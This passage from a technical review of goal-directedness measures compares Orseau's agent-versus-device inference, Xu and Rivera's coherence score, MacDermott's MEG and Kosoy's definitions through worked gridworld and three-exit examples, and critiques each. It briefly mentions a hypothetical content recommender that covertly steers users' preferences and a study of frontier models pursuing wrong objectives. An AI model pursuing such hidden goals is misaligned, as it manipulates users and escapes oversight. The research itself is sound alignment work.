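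Orseau and colleagues used a much smaller set of devices in their experiments. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), and the experimenter decides where it goes. A device responds only to its own last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, one of the four balloons, or nothing. This gives 24 possible contexts, and about 10¹⁴ rules that assign one move to each. In a new context, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in a context n times and made the same move each time, the probability of that move is (n + 1)/(n + 4). The agent mixture has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else.

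The results are negative log-likelihoods (−ln P), so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The odds in the last column follow from the differences.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
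| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is much stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one. The clumsy route is longer, and the blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a wasteful route there contains many moves that the goal predicts but a simple reactive rule doesn't.

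The result for the trajectory along the walls depends heavily on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but argue that a simple rule, turn right at a wall, explains the same behaviour without any intentions. They may well be right. However, the experiment does not compare this rule with the goal of avoiding walls, which a person would naturally propose. That goal is not among the four, so the 45.55 measures how badly the trajectory fits a wish for balloons.

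The method classifies random movement as probably a device, though both descriptions fit it poorly. Guessing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The method has no third category for systems that are neither agents nor simple devices, so it gives only the probability that a system is an agent rather than one of these devices.

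### A change of goal on the way

In the last trajectory, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns round before reaching it and heads for the green one. No single goal explains this path. The negative log-likelihood under the ordinary agent mixture is 92.14, and the device mixture is favoured by about a trillion to 1.

Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change. After step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise may take up another, so changes become less likely over time. Allowing changes adds at most ln(t + 1) to the score of an agent that never changes its goal, which is 4.6 after 99 steps. This technique did not combine well with averaging over all values of ε, so they used 50 evenly spaced values instead. With goal changes allowed, the agent's score falls from 92.14 to 30.30. The trajectory and the four goals are the same as before, but the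 different assumption about how long goals last turns overwhelming evidence for a device into overwhelming evidence for an agent.

Orseau and colleagues also plot the posterior over the four goals step by step. From step 3 to step 19 the triangle appears to be heading for anything but the magenta balloon, and this becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor. Yet the posterior doesn't favour any one of the other three. Later, as the triangle moves away from the blue balloon, its new target is uncertain again until it passes the entrance to the middle corridor, and only then does the posterior settle on green. (At one point the paper calls the first balloon magenta, but the posterior and the rest of the description fit blue.)

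This uncertainty does not weaken the agent description. When three of the four goals lead to the same next step, the agent mixture predicts that step well even though the three remain tied.

The run to exit B from the introduction to Bayesian IRL, where the agent chose the better action four times in five, illustrates this numerically. An agent that wants B or C enters the corridor with probability 0.8, and one that wants A does so with probability 0.2. The average over the three goals is 0.6, against 0.5 for a coin, so this step favours the agent having a goal over the coin by a factor of 1.2 and leaves B and C tied at 44 per cent each. The choice of B then distinguishes B from C but adds no evidence that the agent had a goal, because the average probability of choosing B at that point is exactly 0.5, the same as the coin's.

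The gridworld case is less clear than this, because the odds of 700 trillion to 1 are for the whole trajectory, and by the end of it the observer knows that the target is green. Orseau and colleagues give no odds for the period when three goals were still possible.

### Policies drawn from random rewards

Since every policy is optimal for some reward, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, ask how large a share of rewards a policy is optimal for. Xu and Rivera developed the idea in a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. It compares three ways of generating a policy:

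- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a policy at random, with every deterministic policy equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws the reward for every transition independently and evenly from between −1 and 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal for the result.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) does the same but gives rewards to only some of the transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero. The number of transitions with rewards is itself random.

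The score G of a policy π compares two of these, for example

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

The numerator is again a marginal likelihood. Xu and Rivera add sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, because otherwise a convoluted reward that nobody would call a goal counts as much as a simple one. They also propose a version for imperfect agents, which draws a tolerance and then a policy whose return is within that tolerance of the best possible return.

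URS draws a reward independently for each of the three exits, so all six rankings of the exits are equally likely. The probability of each behavior is then the share of rankings in its feasible set. Going to B is optimal when B ranks first, which happens in two of the six rankings, so its probability is 1/3. "Take A (would choose B)" is optimal only under the ranking A, B, C, so its probability is 1/6.

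| Policy | Under UPS | Under URS | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Go to C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Take A (would choose B) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Take A (would choose C) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

An observer who sees only which exit the agent uses gets the same scores. Exit A then has probability 1/3 under URS and 1/2 under UPS, so the ratio is again 2/3.

By this measure, an agent that walks straight out of its favourite exit is less goal-directed than a coin-tosser would be on average. In any MDP, G averages exactly 1 over all deterministic policies, so some of them can score above 1 only if others score below it. The policies that take A lose out because they fit fewer rewards, which is also why they reveal more about the agent's reward. (The figures assume that only exits carry rewards, and would be different if the step into the corridor could carry one too.)

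Xu and Rivera suggest that a goal-directed policy should do well under many rewards, and that this indicates an ability to generalise across tasks. The example gives some reason to doubt this, because "Go to B" is a single fixed route. The route suits a third of all rewards, but that doesn't show whether the agent would take another route if it wanted something else.

If ties are split evenly, USS gives the same probabilities here as URS, because choosing at random which exits have a reward still leaves all six rankings equally likely. The score that compares USS with URS is therefore 1 for every policy.

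### Estimating G with a classifier

In an MDP with ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Drawing random rewards and counting how often a given policy turns out to be optimal would take millions of draws. Xu and Rivera get round this by reversing the question. They generate equal numbers of policies by URS and by UPS, label them, and train a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy. With equal numbers, Bayes' rule gives

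P(URS | π) = P(π | URS) / [P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)]

and therefore

G(π) = P(URS | π) / [1 − P(URS | π)]

In the three-exit example, a perfect classifier would give "go to B" a 4/7 probability of coming from URS, and dividing 4/7 by 3/7 recovers 4/3. A real classifier uses whatever features it is given, so it estimates the score for policies that share those features.

The first experiments used 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had an action that stayed in that state (a self-loop). Xu and Rivera solved half of the MDPs for rewards drawn by USS and assigned random policies to the other half. They compared several sets of features: the policy and the transition table; the time the policy takes to enter a loop and the loop's length; the number of states directly reachable from those the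 policy visits; and whether the policy takes self-loops.

Self-loops were the most informative feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies generated from rewards took fewer self-loops and passed through states with more ways out. The difference in self-loops is expected, since a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of all states on average, while an optimal policy does so only where staying is optimal. Xu and Rivera connect these differences to earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who showed that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries. Entering the corridor is a small example, since it leaves two exits available instead of one.

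The same features did not separate USS from URS. Xu, Ngo and Soto had found the two scores to be nearly equal in these small MDPs, much as in the three-exit example.

Another result limits where G is useful. Xu and Rivera generated MDPs without this structure, in which each action leads to a random distribution over next states, and solved for the optimal policy under each of 10,000 random rewards. The policies were spread almost evenly, with the most common one appearing between one and three times. Making the rewards sparser did not change this. MDPs with deterministic transitions but no guaranteed self-loops gave a similar, slightly weaker result.

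A likely reason is that if every action can lead almost anywhere, the future is much the same whatever the agent does, so the best action is the one with the best immediate reward. Because rewards are drawn independently, each action is equally likely to be that one. The policy then shows almost no sign of having been optimised for a reward. But the test is too coarse to prove that G is close to 1 for every policy. If these MDPs also had about a million policies, one with a score of 100 would appear only about once in 10,000 draws.

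In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) want to predict what an expert would do in a new environment. They prove that in some MDPs a uniform prior over rewards makes some deterministic policies more likely than others. Xu and Rivera want to measure this difference, but Lazzati and Metelli regard it as a bias, because it amounts to prior knowledge about the expert that the observer doesn't have.

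They construct priors without it by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. Roughly, the amount by which the other actions fall short comes from the same range whichever action is best, so every deterministic policy is equally likely. With such a prior, G would be 1 for all of them.

### Tests on trained agents

Taxi is a standard reinforcement learning environment in which a taxi on a small grid picks up and delivers a passenger. It has 500 states and six actions, and Xu and Rivera considered exact solutions intractable in such an environment. They approximated the sampling by training 50 agents on rewards drawn by URS and 50 on sparse rewards that were close to zero in 99 per cent of states. A graph neural network learned to distinguish the two groups well. To test whether it had learned to recognise goal-directedness, they gave it policies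 from outside the training data.

The classifiers placed agents trained on Taxi's own reward firmly with URS, although this reward is fairly sparse, with 20 points for a delivery and small penalties otherwise, and the agents might be expected to resemble those trained on sparse rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas an agent with a randomly placed reward can return and collect it repeatedly. Policies that used a search algorithm to plan ahead got similar but less confident ratings. The experimenters also took trained agents and replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was. To their surprise, this moved the ratings even further towards URS.

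The classifier failed one test outright. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops that no long-term goal could explain, but the ratings stayed about the same. They then exchanged the actions in pairs, which in Taxi swaps north with south and east with west but still leaves the taxi in place wherever it would have stayed before. The ratings still did not change. Since the classifier gave the same rating to a taxi driving in exactly the wrong direction, it was not detecting the pursuit of a destination, and Xu and Rivera conclude that it was probably measuring how often a policy stays put.

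An earlier post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), was more optimistic. It used a slightly different method, with sparse rewards only in states that end a run, and reported that the ratings matched intuition, including for policies with scrambled actions. But its ratings began to fall for agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, although those agents should have been better at their task. Xu and Rivera call their own Taxi results inconclusive. That seems too generous for the scrambled policies, since the classifier was wrong in the one case where the right answer was fairly clear.

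Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023 and that is far behind the systems of 2026. They fine-tuned copies of it on a set of mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one or ten random tokens in each text, as an analogue of dense and sparse rewards. They then used a classifier to try to tell the copies apart from their internal activations. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked them in the right order, from the one-token copies as the most sparse to the every-token copies as the least. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy.

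This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect, at least in one model. Treating that effect as evidence of goal-directedness depends on the analogy with sparse rewards, which was already problematic in Taxi. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be responding to peculiarities of their fine-tuning process.

### Later measures for language models

Researchers have more recently asked similar questions about language models without drawing rewards from a prior. In 2026, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog examined whether the failures of frontier models look more like consistent pursuit of a wrong objective or like incoherence, meaning behaviour that optimises no consistent objective. It discussed an earlier survey in which experts judged more intelligent entities, including people, animals and organisations, to be less coherent.

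*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a task that the evaluator sets, such as building a tower in a simulated world of blocks. It first establishes what the model can do, then compares the model's actual performance with what full use of those abilities would achieve. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than random choice, and 1 means that it makes full use of its abilities. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best tower, but this does not lower its score. The task fixes the reward in advance, so there is no need to average over rewards. However, the score covers only the goals an evaluator has thought to set, and a model with a low score might be pursuing a different goal.

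## Definitions that use the best-fitting reward

One can measure goal-directedness by finding the single goal that best predicts the behaviour and asking how good that prediction is. This avoids averaging over a reward prior, which includes many goals that predict the behaviour badly. MacDermott and colleagues took this approach in maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), presented at NeurIPS 2024. MEG requires a class of candidate goals but no prior over them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, also looks for the best goal but subtracts a penalty for its complexity.

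### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues express a goal as a utility function. In an MDP, the utility of a run is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Their measure of how far an agent pursues a given utility function has to allow for every level of competence, because real agents make mistakes. For each average utility u that some policy can attain, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that attains u. They therefore assume nothing about the agent except how well it does.

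In an MDP, these are the policies of MCE agents, one for each value of α. At α = 0 the agent acts at random, and as α grows it approaches perfection. Negative values are allowed too, and make the agent do worse than chance. The MEG of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over α of E[Σ (log π_α(a | s) − log(1/|A|))]

where π_α is the MCE policy for U, the sum runs over the decisions in a run, |A| is the number of available actions, and the average is over the runs that π produces. Each term compares the probability that π_α gives to the agent's actual choice with the probability of guessing it. MEG can't be negative, because α = 0 always achieves 0. It can't exceed log |A| per decision, and it reaches this limit if π is the only optimal policy. (Dennett's lectern has only one available action, and log 1 is 0.)

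The paper's example is a mouse that is equally likely to see cheese on its left or its right, and then moves left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best α is about 0.69, because the MCE policy then gets the cheese equally often. The natural logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

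At the best α, the MCE policy always has the same average utility as the observed policy. MacDermott and colleagues use this fact to find the best α, raising α if the agent does better than the current MCE policy and lowering it if the agent does worse. Because the score is concave in α, this leads to the maximum. If every run has the same number of decisions and actions, average utility is the only feature of the behaviour that affects the score. For example, a mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, just as a random mouse does, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is 0 even though its movements are perfectly predictable.

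### Changes that leave MEG the same

Replacing U with aU + b, for any a other than 0, does not change MEG, because a policy has an average utility of u before the change exactly when it has an average utility of au + b afterwards. The same policies therefore tie before and after, and the most random policy in each tied group stays the same.

Letting α vary makes the scale of the utilities irrelevant. With α fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that never misses is −0.13. If we double the utilities to 2 and −2, it rises to −0.018, and the mouse seems more goal-directed only because we changed the units. When α is free, halving it cancels the doubling, so the maximum average log-probability stays the same.

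Potential shaping doesn't change MEG either. It changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀), so the average utility of every policy shifts by the same constant, and the argument for b applies. S′-redistribution doesn't change the average utility of any policy. MEG is therefore the same for an agent that wants to reach exit B and for one that wants to slide into C on the wet floor, even though they would behave differently once the floor dried.

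The number a may also be negative, so MEG is the same for U and −U. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 with respect to the utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues consider this natural for a measure of how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does. The unsigned score shows whether the cheese matters to the mouse, but predicting where the mouse will go also requires the sign.

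### When the utility function is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class can be, for instance, all utility functions of certain target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

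For the three exits, let the class contain all rewards given at the exits. Suppose that an agent that leaves by A then makes one more choice, between two actions that have no effect, so that every run has two decisions. An agent that tosses a coin for each decision then leaves by A half the time and by B and C a quarter of the time each. With logarithms to base 2, a reward scores 1 bit for each choice it predicts with certainty.

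An agent that goes to B scores 2 bits, since the reward (0, 1, 0) with a very large α predicts both of its choices. An agent that takes A scores 1 bit, because no reward at the exits can predict a choice that has no effect. MEG averages only over situations the agent gets into, so what it would have done in the corridor doesn't count.

Every reward with B strictly highest achieves the same 2 bits as (0, 1, 0), including (1, 3, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (−1000, 3, 2.9). Every reward with B strictly lowest also achieves them, with a very large negative α. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score, but the observer learns only that B is at one end of the agent's ranking.

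MEG gives different scores to some rewards within the feasible set. The all-zero reward scores 0, and (0, 1, 1) scores 1 bit because it leaves the choice in the corridor to chance. An optimal policy is weaker evidence of a goal if other policies are equally good.

An agent's mistakes narrow down the best-fitting reward much further. The agent that wanted only B chose the better action four times in five, so it used A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.64 and 0.16. Its score is 0.50 bits, and the best-fitting reward is about (0, 1, 0.25), up to scale, sign and an added constant. Its actual reward, (0, 1, 0), scores 0.49. The agent appears to like C because it was Boltzmann-rational, while MEG fits an MCE agent to its behaviour. The error is small here, but it shows that a wrong model of an agent's mistakes can be enough to make the best-fitting goal slightly wrong.

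MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an end T only through a means S, its MEG with respect to S is at least as high as its MEG with respect to T. For any utility function over T, we can define one over S that gives each value of S the average utility of whatever T follows from it. Every policy has the same average utility under both functions, so they predict the behaviour equally well. If there is coffee behind exit B nine days in ten and none anywhere else, a reward of 0.9 for using exit B makes the same predictions as a reward of 1 for coffee. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting to see what the agent is ultimately after, but can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about the coffee or the exit.

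### Results in a gridworld

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function they could find in a class of small neural networks that assign a utility to each square.

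They first varied the agent's competence. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 had an MEG of 2.4 with respect to the true reward and 26.1 with respect to the best-fitting utility function found. At ε = 0.5 the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and from 0.7 upwards both were close to 0. MEG should fall as the agent acts more randomly, and it did, but the paper doesn't discuss the tenfold gap at ε = 0.1. The gap probably arises because MEG with respect to a known reward depends only on the agent's average utility, which a few random steps next to a cliff can greatly reduce. A utility function chosen to fit the behaviour need not penalise falling off the cliff so heavily.

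They then made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares along the top row and the right-hand column, and measured an optimal policy for each version.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MEG with respect to the true reward falls by about half as the goal grows, then rises slightly at the end. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The right-hand column hardly changes because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does.

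The same problem arises for an agent with the reward (0, 1, 1) that happens always to use exit B. Its true goal of leaving by B or C scores 1 bit, and the narrower goal of leaving by B scores 2. The difference would matter if someone blocked exit B, since the agent would get the same reward by leaving through C. Similarly, in CliffWorld, an observer who treated the best-fitting reward function as the agent's goal would underestimate how many squares would satisfy that goal.

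The top row of the table also shows a limitation of the search. The functions it finds score 34.3 on average, while the true reward scores 37.8. A network of this size can probably represent the true reward quite closely, so the best function in the class should score at least as well. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm may get stuck before it finds the best network, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

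### What happens if any reward is allowed

Suppose the class contains every reward that can depend on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

When α is 1, the soft Q-function at the last decision is the reward, log π(a | s). The sum of exp(Q) over all actions is therefore the sum of their probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so reaching the last decision is worth 0 whatever state the agent is in. The soft Q-function at the previous decision is then also log π(a | s), and the same reasoning applies at every earlier decision. An MCE agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), which equals π(a | s).

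Every such policy is thus soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities. An agent that enters the corridor four times in five gets a reward of −0.22 for entering and −1.61 for leaving by A, and these rewards predict its behaviour as well as anything could. A deterministic policy needs a different reward because log 0 is undefined, but a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else predicts it perfectly in the limit as α grows. MEG then measures only how predictable the agent is, so the mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score.

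MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's actions out of the target variables. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring a language model's MEG with respect to the text it outputs. However, this only helps if the actions can't be inferred from the remaining variables. Which of the three exits the agent took shows nearly everything it did, so the class of exit rewards is already too rich. The 0.50 bits for the agent that makes mistakes is exactly its predictability, which is 0.28 bits for the choice at the start plus 0.28 × 0.8 bits for the choice in the corridor, which it reaches four times in five.

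The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the agent cares about. MEG may then be low for a highly goal-directed system, and MacDermott and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that it is absent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues hope that researchers may one day find the right variables by studying a network's inner workings, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that this approach depends on how one interprets the internal states. The score does depend on the choice of variables, but once an observer has chosen the exits as the target, how well exit rewards predict the agent is a matter of fact.

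Small differences in behaviour can also change the score substantially. "Go to B" and "take A (would choose B)" differ in a single decision but score 2 bits and 1 bit respectively. In a larger MDP, one different action at the start can send two otherwise identical agents into different regions, and their scores can then differ by any amount. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and observing the agent's response might distinguish its real goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

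### Averaging and maximising

The same evidence can support a goal under one approach and count against it under the other. Suppose, as under Xu and Rivera's URS, that a perfect agent is equally likely to prefer each of the three exits, and that the observer sees one run.

| Exit used | Probability for a coin | Average over rewards | Best-fitting reward | Evidence from the average | Evidence from the best fit |
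|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | −0.6 bits | 1 bit |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 bits | 2 bits |

When the agent takes A, the average predicts its action less accurately than a coin flip, because two of the three possible goals would have led it to act differently. The best-fitting reward can't predict worse than a coin flip, because α can always be set to 0.

The best-fitting reward scores 1.6 bits more than the average for either exit. This difference is log₂ 3, the penalty for not knowing beforehand which of three goals the agent has. An observer who picks the goal after seeing the behaviour avoids the penalty. The penalty does not grow with the number of runs, as long as the goal stays the same. If the agent goes to B ten times, the best-fitting reward gives 20 bits and the average gives 18.4. If it goes to A ten times, they give 10 and 8.4 bits, so a goal now explains the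 behaviour better than the coin even under the average.

The penalty can be much larger when the class of goals is larger. If there are a million equally likely goals and only one fits, it is about 20 bits. MEG has no such penalty, so adding utility functions to the class can raise its value but never lower it. The choice of class therefore has to prevent an observer from fitting a goal to whatever the agent did, as the prior does when averaging over goals.

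MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead penalise complicated utility functions, which brings maximising over goals closer to averaging over them. Suppose a prior gives each goal U a weight of 2 to the power of −C(U), where C(U) is its complexity in bits. The average over all goals is at least as large as the contribution of any single goal U, so in bits it is at least the evidence for U minus C(U). Maximising with a complexity penalty therefore gives a lower bound on the result of averaging with a simplicity prior, and the two are nearly equal if one goal dominates the average.

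### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* applies this kind of penalty to the behaviour itself, defining an agent's telos as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to that behaviour. This difference is large when a short goal accounts for complicated behaviour, and zero when the only suitable utility function is a list of everything the agent does.

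Defining complexity as only the length of the shortest program creates a difficulty. The program "Work out the best policy for U and follow it" is barely longer than a description of U. So if a computer could in principle work out the best policy, that policy is hardly more complex than its goal, however clever it looks.

Kosoy's definition therefore counts the work of computing as well. Her complexity measure C is a weighted sum of the length of a program that builds the agent, the logarithms of the time needed to build it and to run it, and the memory needed for each. Because of the logarithms, searching through all strings of n bits costs about as much as storing n bits. In her definition, a policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

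C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g

The definition compares policies by their expected utility under the beliefs ζ. Kosoy calls ζ a prior, but it is over environments, not rewards. D(ζ) measures how far these beliefs depart from a general preference for simple environments. Any policy that performs as well as π must be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs combined.

In chess, for example, the rules and the goal of checkmate fit on a page, but any program that plays as well as a grandmaster has to contain a great deal of chess knowledge or do a great deal of calculation. An agent can't score highly by doing an easy job in a convoluted way, because the comparison with every π′ makes g low if a simple policy would have done as well.

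The definition also rules out the reward for doing what π does. Since π does as well as itself, it is one of the policies π′, so

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ)

A utility function U that rewards only the actions π would take has to include a description of π, so C(U) is about as large as C(π). This makes g at most about 0. One reader objected that a short extra program can always recover the policy from such a reward, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed about this reward but replied that a policy gets a high g from a different utility function that is much simpler than the policy.

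The agent that goes to B has no such utility function. Its policy, "enter the corridor and leave by B", is about as short to describe as any reward that favours B, so the agent's g is about 0 at best, while its MEG is 2 bits, the maximum. Kosoy's measure is more demanding because it requires the goal to be hard to achieve, so probably no policy in a world of three doors could qualify.

Kosoy also proposed a version based only on program length. She saw that it can work if the agent's beliefs cover every computable environment, because the best policy is then uncomputable, so no program can follow it exactly. Her overview *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* includes a successor called ADAM, and a commenter pointed out a weakness in the version without limits on computing. A short program can come very close to the best policy if it searches for long enough, and even an enormous number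 of search steps can have a short description. Such a program might pursue its goal extremely well and still get a low score. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regarded this version as a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to account for computing resources. That seems right, although it means giving up the simpler definition.

### Whether an intelligent agent has only one utility function

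A high g requires only that some suitable utility function exists, so there might be several, and they might conflict. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's view that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Suppose π scores at least g with a utility function U and beliefs ζ, and also with another such pair. According to the conjecture, for any small margin, if g is high enough, an optimal policy for the other pair comes within that margin of the best possible result for U under ζ.

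One reader objected that this would not identify U, because two different utility functions, such as (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1), can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that optimises U, not necessarily to infer U. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hoped to extend this to an agent that does its best with limited computing power, so that someone with more computing power could pursue the same goal more effectively. She added that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

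Her reply makes the conjecture weaker than its informal summary. The utility function would be well defined only up to differences that hardly affect results in the environments the agent considers possible. This could still be quite informative, because Kosoy's policies cover every possible history. If the agent thinks exit B might be blocked, its policy includes what it would do in that case, so (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1) no longer have the same optimal policy.

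In a later proposal for aligning AI with its user's goals, Kosoy used a more direct formula for how intelligently π pursues a given U:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π by U)

If each deterministic policy is equally likely, going to B scores 2 bits for the reward (0, 1, 0), because only one policy in four does as well. Taking A scores 1 bit for (1, 0, 0). These scores are the same as under MEG, but here the sign of the reward matters. Going to B scores 0 for the reward (0, −1, 0), because every policy does at least as well.

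The proposal then makes the probability of U proportional to 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. This gives a posterior over utility functions instead of a single best fit. For an agent that goes to B, the narrow goal (0, 1, 0) is twice as probable as (0, 1, 1) if both are equally simple.

The result depends on how one draws the random policies. If all sequences of actions are equally likely, each further action makes it less likely that a random policy would match the agent exactly. After enough actions, the most probable goal is to do exactly what this agent does, even though describing that goal requires a complete copy of the agent. Drawing simple policies more often avoids this, because the chance of matching the agent then can't fall much below 2^(−L), where L is the length of the agent's program. Kosoy described the formula for inferring utility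 functions as only her best guess after thinking about it briefly.

*The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* contains another conjecture that an agent's utility function is unique. A commenter asked whether one could change the utility of a strange position in Go from −1 to −1.01 without affecting the winning strategy. Kosoy accepted the point and called the conjecture as stated "obviously false". One can set the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never chooses to 0, and the agent's policy remains optimal. She suggested that the conjecture might be repairable, but even an agent that has considered every possible environment does not reveal how bad it considers the options it always rejects.

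## What the spread of the posterior over rewards consists of

MEG measures only how well the best-fitting goal predicts the behaviour. Bayesian IRL keeps every reward that might explain the behaviour, and even after long observation the posterior usually still covers many of them. Ramachandran and Amir checked that their algorithm was not causing this spread. For an MDP with 16 states, they compared the rewards the algorithm sampled with randomly generated rewards under which an expert had actually followed the observed path. The two sets of points looked very similar, so the spread was genuine. But such a spread can consist of different things, only some of which are uncertainty about what the agent wants.

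### Flat directions

A flat direction is a way of changing the reward that never changes the predicted behaviour. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known α, adding the same number to the rewards at all three exits is a flat direction. Raising the reward at exit C alone is not, because the agent would then choose C more often.

To see what data can do in such a case, describe each reward by its class c, which contains all the rewards equivalent to it, and its position k within that class. The behaviour D depends only on the class, so P(D | c, k) = P(D | c), and Bayes' rule gives

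P(c, k | D) = P(D | c) P(c) P(k | c) / P(D) = P(c | D) × P(k | c)

The data affect only the first factor. Given the class, the posterior probability of each position equals its prior probability, however much data the observer collects.

Suppose the observer's prior for the reward at each exit is uniform between 0 and 10, independently of the others. After enough runs, the observer knows that B is worth one unit more than C and two more than A. The rewards at A, B and C must then be (k − 2, k, k − 1), where k lies between 2 and 10 to keep all three within the bounds. Every value of k in this range is equally likely, and further runs don't change that.

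The observer has still learned a little about k. The expected reward at B was 5 before the first run and is now 6, because B can't be worth less than 2 if it is worth two units more than A. This information came entirely from learning the class. If the prior instead gave the three rewards independent normal distributions with the same variance, their average would be independent of the differences between them, so the observer would learn nothing about the average from behaviour.

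Statisticians know this situation well. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) considers models in which different parameter values predict the same data. A Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1, but some quantities always have exactly the same distribution before and after the data. The average reward is one such quantity in the example with normal priors, as is the relative position of k within its permitted range in the example with uniform priors.

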